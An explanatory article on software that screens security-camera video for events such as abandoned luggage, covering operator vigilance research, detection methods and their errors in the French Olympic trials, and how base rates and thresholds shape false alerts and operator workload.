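# Automated Screening of Security Video and the Human Decision on Alerts

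## Security cameras, control rooms and first-pass screening

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) is a system of cameras that send their pictures to a limited set of screens and recorders instead of broadcasting them. Railways, airports, city councils, shops and schools use CCTV to record video they can search after an incident, and to watch live so that somebody can step in while an incident is still happening. The recordings have proved useful. In *See no evil*, a review of the psychology of surveillance work, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues cite a Scotland Yard count in which CCTV footage played a part in 86 of 90 murder cases over one year and was key to solving 65 of them. Live watching has a weaker record, in large part because there is far more video than people to watch it.

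In first-pass screening, software analyses all the video from a set of cameras and selects which moments to show a person. When it picks out an event on its list, such as an unattended bag on a platform, it alerts an operator, the person in the control room who watches cameras and handles alerts. The operator looks at the pictures, judges whether the event is real and matters, and decides what to do. Nobody watches most of the remaining video live.

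### The control room

In a control room, operators call up camera feeds on a desk or wall of screens, steer the cameras that can turn and zoom, and talk by radio or telephone to guards and police. Some of this work is reactive. For example, a shop reports a thief and gives a description, and the operator tries to find and follow that person. The rest is proactive, which means the operator looks for trouble that nobody has reported and that may never happen. First-pass screening helps with the proactive work.

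Proactive watching is dull. Hodgetts and colleagues describe a study of a British college campus where round-the-clock monitoring of 11 cameras found no incidents in three weeks, and operators passed the time with newspapers and crosswords. A typical rota has four 12-hour day shifts, two days off and then four 12-hour night shifts. Telephones, radio traffic and colleagues' conversations distract operators from the screens. Keval and Sasse (2010), in *Not the Usual Suspects*, observed work in 13 control rooms, interviewed 38 operators and 13 managers, and found that poorly configured technology was also one cause of failure.

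Hodgetts and colleagues report rooms with up to 50 screens to monitor at once, and single operators responsible for as many as 175 cameras. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, but only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the official assessment of France's trials of screening software. Even if there were fifty operators, all on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras.

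Adding cameras does not increase the attention available to monitor them. Russell's *The Human Ceiling*, an undated white paper from Ambient.ai, which sells AI for physical security, describes a field study in which proactive surveillance fell by up to 47 percent after a city went from 14 cameras to 146.

Operators cope by choosing which feeds to watch, such as the car park where thefts have been a problem lately or the nightclub door at closing time. Hodgetts and colleagues cite research in which trained operators, given the choice, spent more time on a single feed they had chosen than on the multi-screen display. This is sensible, but the choice rests on habit, recent experience and sometimes prejudice. Observers of control rooms have repeatedly found operators following young men in hooded sweatshirts on camera. Operators were therefore selecting a small part of the video to watch long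 before software took over the job.

### What experiments found about watching screens

In a classic 1973 experiment, Tickner and Poulton asked people to spot staged suspicious events on 4, 9 or 16 television pictures at once. Russell reports that participants caught about 83 or 84 percent of the events on 4 and 9 pictures and about 64 percent on 16, and that this result gave the industry its rule of thumb that one person should watch no more than about 16 feeds. However, Hodgetts and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Stainer and others in which detection got worse as the amount of visual information grew, whether in one busy scene or across several. A single camera on a crowded concourse may therefore be harder to watch than a bank of cameras on empty corridors.

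Even if one person could watch sixteen feeds, SNCF would still need 1,250 people watching at any given moment to cover its 20,000 station cameras, without counting those on trains. Russell calculates that staffing one post day and night takes close to five full-time employees, so SNCF would need more than 6,000 in total. They would be working at the level of performance at which Tickner and Poulton's observers missed about a third of the events.

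People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a simulated luggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In real control rooms, targets are about as rare as in that last case, or rarer.

Time on watch also matters, though its effect is less simple than the security industry tends to assume. As a watch goes on, people become slower or less successful at noticing rare events, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth first measured it in 1948 by having observers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report unusual jumps. Later experimenters found it in tasks as short as 10 or 12 minutes. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think attention runs down, while others think people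 stay able to do the task but become less willing to put effort into it.

Results for working CCTV operators are mixed. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) showed 42 full-time operators a 90-minute video and asked them to detect four kinds of behaviour. As a group, the operators' performance did not decline. The researchers then added 31 novices and split the operators into generalists and specialists, according to the surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse over time, while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. Overall, the 73 participants missed half of the target behaviours and reported many that had not occurred.

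An alert person looking at the right screen can also miss something plainly visible because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested this in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, using a scene similar to those that bag-detection software is meant to catch. They asked 171 people to imagine they were CCTV operators and to describe aloud anything suspicious in footage of an alley. Of these, 84 were soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties, and 87 were university students and staff who had never done it. In the last 50 seconds of the footage, a group of people quarrelled, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle. A woman walked in behind them and was in view for nine seconds. Some viewers saw her put a parcel on the ground, look straight into the camera and leave. Others saw the same woman dressed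 as a pirate, with no parcel.

Afterwards, 55 percent of those who had watched the parcel version could not report and correctly describe what the woman with the parcel did. For the pirate, the figure was 79 percent. The soldiers did no better than the novices, and people who had been watching for 43 minutes did no worse than those who had watched for two minutes. When Näsholm and colleagues counted any mention of a figure in the background as a success, 24 percent still missed the woman with the parcel.

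The experiment used one clip on one screen, with a built-in distraction, so its percentages do not carry over to a railway station. Before the experiment, Näsholm and colleagues showed the short clip to 20 other people and told them what to look for, and all 20 found it. This group was small and knew something was coming, but the gap between it and the main group is the best argument for first-pass screening in this literature, because people often miss an unexpected parcel that they would find if something directed them to it.

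### The claim about twenty minutes

Vendors and trade writers often reduce all this to the claim that operators miss most of what happens on their screens after about 20 minutes. *Editor’s view*, a column in the trade magazine Security Buyer, put the loss at over 90 percent of information and credited unnamed research "quoted extensively on the web".

Russell traces the 20-minute figure to a guide for American schools that Mary Green of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, prepared for the research arm of the Department of Justice. In the guide, *Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, Green (1999) wrote that after only 20 minutes of watching and evaluating screens, most people's attention had sunk "to well below acceptable levels". According to Russell, Rhodes (2002), then chief technologist of the General Accounting Office, the audit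 office of Congress, repeated the sentence almost word for word to a congressional subcommittee in *National Preparedness*. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union quoted it when he testified against a camera system before the council of Washington, D.C., and attributed it to experiments by government security experts. Campaigners used the claim to argue that cameras do not work, and vendors use it to sell camera software.

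Green's sentence doesn't include a miss rate. Russell could not trace a source for the versions that do, such as 45 percent missed after 12 minutes and 95 percent after 22, and rejects them despite working for a company that would profit from them. Green (2005) also changed the time limit in the draft second edition of *The Appropriate and Effective Use of Security Technologies in U.S. Schools*, writing that people become very poor at detecting suspicious events after 30 to 60 minutes, even if they know what the event will be. The draft cites three studies from 1961 to 1973, including one by Tickner and Poulton, whose observers still caught most of the events on sixteen pictures.

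The claim that operators miss most activity after 20 minutes has no identifiable study behind it. Attention often declines, sometimes faster than that, but Donald and colleagues' specialists improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed limit. Frequent breaks, the remedy the claim suggests, would not work very well, because Näsholm and colleagues' viewers were already missing the parcel within two minutes.

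### What the software looks for

The French trials supply a convenient list of typical uses. A law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed police, fire services, municipal police and the security staff of two transport operators to try screening software at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. A decree that August limited the software to eight kinds of event:

- an abandoned object;
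- the presence or use of a weapon;
- a person or vehicle going against the common direction of traffic;
- a person or vehicle entering or standing in a prohibited or sensitive area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- a crowd movement;
- too many people in one place;
- the start of a fire.

The list came out of a national risk analysis for the Games. Abandoned objects ranked among the most critical risks, partly because a suspicious bag brings in a bomb-disposal team and holds up spectators. As the Comité d’évaluation explains, software under this decree could detect an abandoned object but could not search for its owner, and the law ruled out facial recognition altogether. Bidders for the contracts had to offer detection of intrusions, crowd movements and crowd density, while detection of abandoned objects, weapons, falls and fires was optional. In the trials, performance varied widely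 from one kind of event to another.

An alert is a message from the software that one of these events may be happening on a particular camera. The software can be wrong in two ways. A false alert reports an event that did not happen, as when the software mistakes a shadow or a seated passenger for an abandoned suitcase. A missed event is a real event for which the software raised no alert. Each false alert appears on the screen and takes up a few seconds of somebody's time, but a missed event goes unnoticed unless a person finds it some other way. An operator who has had a quiet shift therefore cannot tell whether nothing happened or the software missed something.

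### Who does what, before and after

First-pass screening moves two of the four steps between camera and response from people to software.

| Step | Operators alone | With first-pass screening |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Operators, on the feeds they have on screen | Software, on every camera connected to it |
| Selecting | Operators, by briefing, experience and hunch | Software, by a list of events and settings fixed beforehand |
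| Verifying | The operator who noticed something | The operator who receives the alert |
| Responding | The operator decides; guards, station staff or police act | The operator decides; guards, station staff or police act |

The bottom half of the table hardly changes, and public authorities emphasise this when they describe these systems. CNIL, the French data protection authority, explained that authorised agents check each alert, decide whether to validate it, and then choose how to respond, including whether to call the competent services. The Comité d’évaluation likewise calls the software a decision aid that in no case replaces people.

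Verification is a different task, however, when a machine has selected what the operator sees. An operator watching the platform may have seen a man put down his suitcase and walk over to the departures board, while one who opens an alert sees a suitcase with nobody near it. Hodgetts and colleagues use nearly the same example to show how much the interpretation of a scene depends on context, such as how long the bag has been there and whether its owner has left the station or only stepped away for a moment. The operator has to recover that context from the recording or from other cameras for each alert. An operator who spends the day reviewing a machine's suggestions may also develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

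### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawmakers describe a person's place in such a system with three phrases, which people often use loosely. The phrases are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing, for example when an alert about a bag arrives while the only operator is on the telephone.

With a human in the loop, no announcement plays, nobody closes the platform, and nobody moves the bag until the operator has looked at the alert and made a decision. The French trials worked this way. The law allowed the software only to draw attention to an event.

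With a human on the loop, the operator supervises, and the system acts on an alert unless the operator cancels within a set time. It might play a recorded announcement asking the owner of an unattended item to come back, or stop the escalators that lead to the platform.

When the human is out of the loop, the system acts without waiting for the operator's approval. The operator cannot stop it, either because there is no way to do so or because it acts too quickly.

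One installation can combine these arrangements. The same alert could trigger an announcement automatically while a person decides whether to call the police, so the label describes a particular response, not the whole system. It also covers only what happens after an alert. If the software never flags the bag, the operator has nothing to act on, even in a system with a human in the loop. For video that the software doesn't flag, its decision is usually the only one made in time.

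## How software decides that an object has been left unattended

On video, an abandoned suitcase is a patch of pixels that changed once and then stayed the same. Screening software has to infer from that patch that somebody put down a bag and left. The classic method builds a model of the empty scene, subtracts it from each new frame, and looks for anything new that has stopped moving. It then decides whether the object is a bag, links it to an owner, starts a timer when the owner leaves, and raises an alert when the time is up. Neural networks now do several of these steps, but the steps still help show where the software goes wrong.

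### Subtracting the empty scene

Because a fixed camera films the same floor, walls and benches, the software can keep a background model, which stores the normal appearance of each pixel, and compare every new frame with it. The software labels pixels that differ from the model as foreground and joins neighbouring ones into blobs. Ideally, each blob is one person, trolley or bag.

The model has to change with the scene, because daylight shifts and staff move the furniture. In the simplest version, the software updates a running average for each pixel with every frame:

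new background value = (1 − α) × old background value + α × current value

The learning rate α is a small number, such as 0.002. Working systems usually store several typical colours for each pixel instead of one average, so that a flickering lamp does not count as new each time it changes. These systems also have a learning rate.

Updating the background average makes unattended bags hard to find, because the average drifts towards the colour of a stationary suitcase until the software treats the suitcase as background. This takes seconds with a high learning rate. A low rate keeps the suitcase in the foreground for minutes, but also keeps shadows and changes of light there. Subtraction also does not distinguish a stationary suitcase from a passing traveller, since neither belongs to the empty scene.

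### Two backgrounds

In 2008, Porikli, Ivanov and Haga used this drift by running two background models at once, one that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly. *Static Object Detection Based on a Dual Background Model and a Finite-State Machine* (Heras Evangelio and Sikora, 2011) explains how this method works and where it fails.

Suppose a dark suitcase with a brightness of 60 covers a floor pixel with a brightness of 180, and the software counts a pixel as foreground when it differs from the model by more than 30. The difference starts at 120 and shrinks by a factor of (1 − α) with each frame, so the suitcase blends into the background after n frames, where 120 × (1 − α)ⁿ = 30. At 25 frames a second, a fast model with α = 0.002 absorbs the suitcase after about 28 seconds. A slow model with α = 0.0002 takes about 4 minutes and 37 seconds. Between those two times, the pixel is background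 in the fast model and foreground in the slow one. A passing traveller covers the pixel for a second or two, too briefly for either model to adapt, so the traveller is foreground in both.

| Slow model | Fast model | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Background | Empty scene |
| Foreground | Foreground | Something that is moving or has only just stopped |
| Foreground | Background | Something new that has stayed still |
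| Background | Foreground | Floor that has reappeared after an object left |

This method works pixel by pixel, so the software does not have to track people through a crowd, where they constantly block one another from view. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) tested it against a single background model on video of illegally parked vehicles. The single model needed less computing but required tracking to tell stationary objects from moving ones.

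The method stops working once the slow model has also absorbed the suitcase. If somebody then takes the suitcase away, the bare floor no longer matches either model. The fast model soon relearns the floor while the slow one still contains the suitcase. A new object that has stayed still produces the same pattern, so the software falsely reports an abandoned object. Programmers can stop the slow model from updating wherever an object seems to be standing, but if the software was wrong about the object, the mistake stays in the model.

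Heras Evangelio and Sikora's software instead tracks the state of each pixel over time. It uses eleven states, such as "floor", "object that the fast model has absorbed" and "object that both models have absorbed", with rules for moving from one to another. It also stores the last known colour of the floor, which helps it distinguish a suitcase that has been removed from one that has another object in front of it. If staff move a waste bin, an operator can mark it as harmless, and the software only has to change the state of those pixels.

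On scenes from three public video sets, this software found every stationary object. It also flagged people who had stood still for a long time, because it measured change and could not recognise a person. Setting a minimum time that an object must stay still does not solve this on its own. In most of the tests, the minimum was 800 frames, or 32 seconds. Heras Evangelio and Sikora remark that with a limit of about 15 seconds, almost everyone waiting on an underground platform would set off an alarm. The software also had to learn the empty scene before any object arrived. Two of the test videos did not allow this, so the researchers added ten frames of the empty platform at the start.

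### Two definitions of "unattended"

A stationary bag is unattended only if its owner has left, so the software needs a rule for how far away the owner must be, and for how long. Researchers have mostly taken these rules from two public sets of test videos.

One set of definitions comes from a 2006 workshop on Performance Evaluation of Tracking and Surveillance (PETS), for which actors left luggage in a busy British railway station. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* (Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez, 2006) sets them out. An item belongs to the person who brings it into the scene. It is attended while that person touches it or stays within two metres of it, measured along the floor. It is unattended when the person is more than two metres away, and abandoned when the person is more than three metres away. The software should give a warning when an item has been unattended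 for 30 seconds and an alarm when it has been abandoned for 30 seconds.

The other definition comes from the British Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011), the guide to a video library better known as i-LIDS, which includes scenes from an underground station. An object is abandoned if the person who brought it puts it on the floor or a seat, leaves the detection area without it, and has not returned to it more than 60 seconds later. The definition specifies no distance; the detection area is a part of the picture that the Home Office marked out in advance.

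The PETS and i-LIDS rules can produce opposite results. If a traveller leaves a suitcase to read a departures board five metres away, still inside the detection area, the PETS rule triggers an alarm after 30 seconds and the i-LIDS rule never does. If the traveller instead waits just outside the area, a metre from the suitcase, the suitcase counts as attended under PETS but as abandoned after a minute under i-LIDS.

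The Home Office also published its formula for scoring systems. It combines the detection rate r, which is the share of real events that produce an alert, with the precision p, which is the share of alerts that are correct:

score = (1 + w) × r × p / (r + w × p)

The weight w sets how much the detection rate counts relative to precision. For abandoned baggage, the Home Office used 0.35 for systems that alert an operator live and 35 for systems that only mark recordings for later analysis. Suppose one system detects 90 percent of abandoned bags with 50 percent precision, and another detects 50 percent with 90 percent precision. The first scores 0.57 for live alerts and 0.88 for marking recordings, while the second scores 0.75 and 0.51. For live alerts, this weighting therefore favours a system that misses half the bags over one that misses a tenth of them but is wrong in half its alerts.

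### One bag, from the floor to the alert

Smith and colleagues built software for the PETS rules and published a frame-by-frame record of one scene. A man walks into the station with ski equipment at frame 994, about 40 seconds into the video. He loiters, and by frame 1802 he is leaning the skis against a wall. At this point the software typically puts a single box around the owner and the luggage, because its tracker follows blobs of foreground without distinguishing people from bags.

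When the man steps away, the single box becomes two. The software scores each box by size and speed, assuming that abandoned luggage is smaller than a person and does not move. It adds up these scores over time, so small boxes that stay still for a long time get the highest totals. A box with a high enough total becomes a candidate, unless it touches the edge of the picture or lies on top of another candidate. By frame 1985, the software has identified the skis as luggage, with their owner still close by.

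To find the owner, the software goes back to the box that was there when the luggage first appeared. If that box moved away while the luggage stayed, the software treats it as the owner's. If the box stayed with the luggage, the software looks for a new box that appeared within 100 pixels and treats that one as the owner's. If there is no such box, it drops the candidate, so a bag cannot cause an alarm unless the software has found its owner.

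Next, the software has to calculate distances in metres. It cannot simply count pixels, because a metre of floor near the camera covers more pixels than a metre at the far end of the hall. Smith and colleagues used the known pattern of the station floor to calculate a homography, a matrix that converts a point in the picture into a position on the floor. The software takes the lowest point of each box as the place where the person or bag touches the ground, converts these points into floor positions, and measures the distance between them.

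By frame 2015 the man is more than three metres away. The timer runs for 30 seconds, and the software gives the warning at frame 2760. It gives the alarm at frame 2767, three frames late and about 38 seconds after he put down the skis.

In five runs on each of seven scenes, the software handled the alarms correctly in six scenes. In the scene it failed, a man with a suitcase was joined by a second man and then left, while the second man stayed beside the suitcase. The software mistook the second man for the owner in every run and never raised an alarm. In one run of another scene, it falsely detected a piece of luggage because station staff's rubbish bins had been moved. PETS supplied no separate training videos, so Smith and colleagues had to adjust some settings on the test videos, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

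### Neural networks

Size and speed are crude ways to recognise a bag. In *Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video*, Smeureanu and Ionescu (2018) instead used convolutional neural networks, which learn from labelled examples to sort images. They still used background subtraction to find candidates. Their software compared frames five apart and deleted whatever had changed, leaving the stationary objects. In one example, these were a suitcase, two people and an underground train.

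One network then classified each object as luggage or not. For each piece of luggage, the software widened the picture to include the surroundings, and another network checked whether anyone was with it. The software ran the networks on every tenth frame and took the majority result for each object. Collecting real training examples from every station would have taken too long, so Smeureanu and Ionescu made their own by pasting bags, and people with bags, onto the background of each scene.

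They tested it on 14 videos from four public sets, including PETS 2006 and part of i-LIDS. A simpler version, with only the luggage network, reached 70 percent precision and a 76 percent detection rate. With both networks and the pasted examples, precision rose to 97 percent and the detection rate to 85 percent, although the detection rate was only 67 percent on the i-LIDS videos. These figures count frames rather than events, so flagging a bag ten seconds late lowers the detection rate even though the operator still gets the alert.

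The network that checks whether someone is with the bag looks for any person near it. It has no record of who brought the bag, so it can mistake a stranger beside it for the owner. Smith and colleagues' software failed in the same way twelve years earlier.

A network can also score well without having learned what a bag looks like. *CNNs for Surveillance Footage Scene Classification* (Contractor, Dixit and Mahajan, 2018), a student project at Stanford, describes a network that sorted whole frames by whether they contained an abandoned bag and got 98 percent of the i-LIDS test frames right. Contractor and colleagues mapped which pixels had influenced its answers and found that these had more to do with the scene than with the bag. The network had learned how the place normally looked and treated unusual things, including a camera flash, as luggage. It missed bags that stood close to other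 stationary objects or were partly out of sight. The training and test videos were separate but came from the same places, so the test could not show how well the network would work at another station.

Many current systems use an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each person and bag in a frame and doesn't need a picture of the empty scene. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, and ordinary program code measures distance and time. In *A System for Real-Time Detection of Abandoned Luggage*, Vrsalović, Lerga and Ivašić-Kos (2025) compared several detectors on pictures from an airport surveillance camera after training them further on images from that setting. Two of the detectors, YOLOv8 and YOLOv11, scored over 88 percent overall and over 96 percent on medium-sized objects. A small version of YOLOv11 had the best score on small objects, 85.8 percent, so the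 researchers chose it for their system.

The score is mean average precision, which averages precision over a range of detection rates and over the kinds of object. It measures how well a detector finds people and bags in single frames, so 88 percent does not mean that the system catches 88 percent of abandoned bags. To catch an abandoned bag, the tracker must also follow both the bag and its owner for half a minute or more while other people walk in front of them. If the owner disappears behind a pillar and the tracker treats the person who comes out as somebody new, the system loses the link between the owner and the bag. Vrsalović and colleagues also tested the complete system in various scenarios with abandoned luggage and call the results promising.

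A detector reports only the kinds of object it was trained to recognise. One trained on suitcases, rucksacks and handbags should not report a puddle, but it may also miss a gas cylinder. Background subtraction would pick up both.

### What the test videos leave out

Each camera's footage of the seven PETS scenes totals less than 14 minutes, and somebody abandons luggage in six of the scenes. At a real station, hours or days may pass between such events on a given camera. Software that raised one false alert an hour on every camera could easily process all seven scenes without a mistake.

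The i-LIDS library is better in this respect. Each of its sets for a given type of event has about 24 hours of video, including long stretches without staged events, and the Home Office kept one set private so that manufacturers could not tune their software to it. But the baggage videos show only two views of one underground station, and some of the events are acted. Contractor and colleagues point out that operators rarely publish real surveillance video for security reasons, so researchers have to work with small sets of mostly simulated scenes.

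Conditions at stations also change after the software is set up. The Comité d'évaluation found that results on working cameras in France differed from those in the laboratory tests done before the contracts were awarded. Technicians had set up the software in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics disrupted detection so badly that some cameras had to stop screening for a time. Cameras connected over the mobile network sometimes sent too few frames a second for the software to work properly.

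### Errors on French cameras

The Comité d'évaluation calls the detection of abandoned objects very uneven. The software usually classified personal luggage correctly when the area around it was completely empty, which is unusual in a station. The table groups the errors by the step that most likely caused them. The two suppliers, Wintics and Videtics, may divide these steps differently in their software, but any system has to perform them.

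| What was on camera | Step that went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The owner stood next to the bag but outside the picture | Linking to an owner: the software cannot measure the distance to someone it has no picture of | False alert |
| The owner was sitting, wore clothes the colour of the floor or wall, or had their legs hidden by luggage | Recognising people: the software did not find the owner | False alert |
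| A stranger came close to the bag after the owner had left | Linking to an owner: the software could not tell one person from another | Missed event |
| A bench, sign or other piece of street furniture | Modelling the scene and classifying: the object belonged there, but the software did not treat it as part of the scene | False alert |
| A cleaner's bucket, bin or machine | Classifying: somebody had left a real object, but it was not luggage | Alert of no use to the operator |
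| A puddle, reflection, shadow or badly lit spot | Subtracting the background and classifying: a change of light looked like an object | False alert |
| Someone sitting or standing still, often a homeless person | Classifying: the software took a person who did not move for an object | False alert |
| A knock, vandalism or maintenance work had moved the camera | Modelling the scene: the detection area no longer matched the picture | False alerts and missed events |

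Furniture caused more than half of SNCF's false alerts for unattended objects during the Olympics. At the Gare du Nord, staff added furniture for the Games after technicians had set up the software. In principle, technicians can easily fix this by setting the software up again with the new furniture in view. They have to do the same when a camera is moved, and the Comité describes the work as tedious.

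Telling owners from strangers is harder. The French software could not identify people, so after several people had stood near a suitcase, it could not determine whether one of them had brought it. Smith and colleagues suggested recording each person's colours to tell people apart, but that helps less when many travellers wear dark coats.

The Comité considers it more serious that the software mistook people for objects. Someone who spends hours in one corner of a station meets the software's test for a stationary object better than most luggage. Homeless people are therefore likely to cause a disproportionate share of these alerts, even though nobody designed the software to look for them.

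Camera position affects nearly all of these errors. Closer cameras produced fewer false alerts, and corridors gave better results than open spaces. Operators often mount cameras high to protect them from damage and theft, but this makes people and bags smaller in the picture and harder to recognise.

Camera height also affected weapon detection, which only Cannes tested. At the film festival, the software raised alerts for people who stretched out an arm or scratched their nose, and it missed some police officers' guns, especially those held close to the body. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected the guns of soldiers on patrol. It also detected a toy gun won at a fairground stall, and it still mistook bag straps and pushchairs for weapons.

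False alerts for people in forbidden areas show why Smith and colleagues measured distances from the feet. In a flat picture, the head and chest of somebody standing on a platform can appear over the track. This sometimes triggered an alert in the French software, so technicians had to redraw the detection areas.

### "Unattended" and "suspicious"

Whether an object is unattended depends on where it is, where its owner is, and how much time has passed. The Comité d’évaluation gives the example of a suitcase that appears alone on camera for a minute while its owner stands just outside the picture. The suitcase is not abandoned, but the Comité accepts that the software could still be said to have worked correctly, since the operator is responsible for checking. If the time limit were two minutes instead of one, the software would not yet have flagged the suitcase.

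Judging whether an object is suspicious means considering what it might be and why it is there. ProtectUK, a British police website on security, advises people who find an item to consider whether it seems to pose an immediate threat to life and whether it is typical of the place. It also advises them to ask people nearby whether they left it or saw who did, and to check whether maintenance staff have been at work. If they decide the item is unattended rather than suspicious, they should examine it further and then treat it as lost property. Software that measures distance and time makes none of these checks, though some newer systems add a vision-language model, which can describe a picture in words, to help judge the scene.

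SNCF distinguished correct alerts from relevant alerts, which are correct and also matter for security. It counted an object as irrelevant if it was empty or its contents were visible, as with a broom or a cleaner's bucket. Luggage and opaque rubbish bags were potentially relevant because their contents were hidden, and gas cylinders were potentially relevant because they are dangerous in themselves. The i-LIDS definition does not make this distinction, and its list of abandoned objects includes newspapers and drinks cans. Under that definition, a rucksack containing a bomb is not abandoned as long as its owner stays on the platform, but a newspaper on a platform seat is abandoned a minute after its reader has left.

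## Alert thresholds, operator workload and missed events

Software that detects unattended bags uses thresholds, the values above which it raises an alert. Somebody has to choose how long the bag must stand alone (30 seconds or 60, for example), how far away its owner must be (two metres or three), and how confident the detector must be that the object is a bag. A lower threshold catches more real events but produces more false alerts. Better software reduces both missed events and false alerts, but some harmless scenes will still look more like the event than some real events do. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a homeland-security research centre in California, makes the same point about software that scores air passengers for risk: the scores of dangerous and harmless people overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

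### Why most alerts are false

A threshold affects both precision (correct alerts ÷ all alerts) and the detection rate (real events that produced an alert ÷ all real events).

Precision depends partly on something outside the software, which is how often the event happens. To see this, divide the video into short moments. Let b be the share of moments that contain a real event, d the detection rate, and f the share of uneventful moments that produce a false alert. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

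precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When events are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is almost 1, so even a very small f exceeds b × d and most alerts are false.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated the precision of software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so b is 0.00002. If the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are still false. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, precision only falls from about 67 percent to 58 percent. False alarms affect precision much more. At 100 false alarms a day, precision is about 2 percent even with perfect detection.

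Abandoned objects are rare on any one camera too. According to the Comité d’évaluation, SNCF puts a security cordon around an average of 14,000 unattended objects a year, or 0.7 for each of its 20,000 station cameras. This figure is rough because it leaves out objects that staff dealt with without a cordon. Software that raised one false alert per camera per week would raise about 74 false alerts for each object that led to a cordon.

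### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A control room has 300 cameras, and 10 real events happen in front of them each day. The software can run at a low threshold (setting A) or a high one (setting B). An operator needs 90 seconds to check each alert.

| Per day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Real events detected | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts per camera | 0.5 | 0.1 |
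| False alerts on all cameras | 150 | 30 |
| All alerts | 159 | 37 |
| Precision | 5.7% | 19% |
| Time spent checking | About 4 hours | 56 minutes |
| Missed events | 1 | 3 |

Setting A looks bad when judged by its precision but good when judged by its errors per minute of video. Of every 100 alerts, 94 are false, but the software raises a false alert in only about 0.035 percent of the 432,000 minutes of video that the cameras together record each day.

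Detecting all 10 events instead of nine would raise precision at setting A only from 5.7 to 6.3 percent. To make half the alerts correct while still detecting nine events, the supplier would have to cut false alerts to nine a day across the whole control room, or one per camera every 33 days.

Going from setting B to setting A adds 122 alerts, of which two are real. The operators spend about three more hours checking alerts, or about an hour and a half for each additional event they find.

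### Precision on test videos

Precision depends on how common the event is, so precision measured on test videos is a poor guide to precision at a station unless events are equally rare in both. *Cerberus* (2025), a paper on a system for detecting unusual events, compensates by adding test sets with duplicated uneventful frames.

A detector's precision falls as abnormal frames become rarer. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) used four public sets of test videos in which between 6 and 82 percent of the frames showed something abnormal. A detector that flags 90 percent of abnormal frames and 5 percent of normal ones would have a precision of 99 percent on the set with the highest share of abnormal frames and 53 percent on the set with the lowest. If one frame in a thousand were abnormal, which is still a lot for a station camera, precision would be under 2 percent.

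Rashidi also ran real but deliberately simple detectors on these videos. Each learned what normal frames looked like in one set and gave a high score to anything different. With the threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of abnormal frames, the median result was 31,931 false alarms an hour. This figure counts individual frames, at 10 per second, so the maximum is 36,000. Working software would merge a run of flagged frames into one alert. The typical detector flagged almost nine in ten normal frames to catch nine in ten abnormal ones, which is no better than picking frames at random. Three-quarters of Rashidi's tests used a detector on a different set of videos from the one it had learned. When detectors stayed with the same set, the average was 26,406 false alarms an hour, which is better than chance but still far too many for an operator.

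In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that judge people's movements from the positions of their joints. They counted whole events, as an operator would, rather than frames. They also smoothed the detectors' scores, applied a threshold and discarded detections too short to be a human action. On one public set of videos, fewer than one in ten of the reported events matched a real one, even though a match required only a 20 percent overlap in time. These detectors look for things like fights and falls, so the result does not carry over to luggage. But it shows that suppliers should report precision per alert, because a frame count can hide how many times the operator is interrupted.

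### The best threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides a rule for choosing a threshold. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes four possible outcomes of each decision (a correct detection, a missed detection, a false alarm or a correct rejection) and three factors that determine the best threshold: how much the scores of real and harmless cases overlap, how common real cases are, and how much harm or benefit each outcome brings.

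If correct decisions cost nothing, the software should raise an alert whenever the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of alerting. That means alerting when

probability that the event is real > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a missed event)

If missing an event is 99 times as bad as a false alert, the software should alert at any probability above 1 percent. A control room that uses this threshold will get mostly false alerts, so low precision does not necessarily mean the threshold is badly set.

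The software usually produces a score instead of a probability. The National Academies' *Appendix D* gives the equivalent rule for a test score. At the best threshold,

(how common the score is among real events) ÷ (how common it is among harmless moments) = ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a missed event)

In the invented control room, if each event takes up one minute of video, b is 1 in 43,200. Suppose a missed event is 1,000 times as bad as a false alert. The right-hand side is then about 43, so the software should alert only on scores at least 43 times as common among real events as among harmless moments. If events became ten times rarer, the figure would be 432. The best threshold therefore rises as events become rarer and falls as missing one becomes worse.

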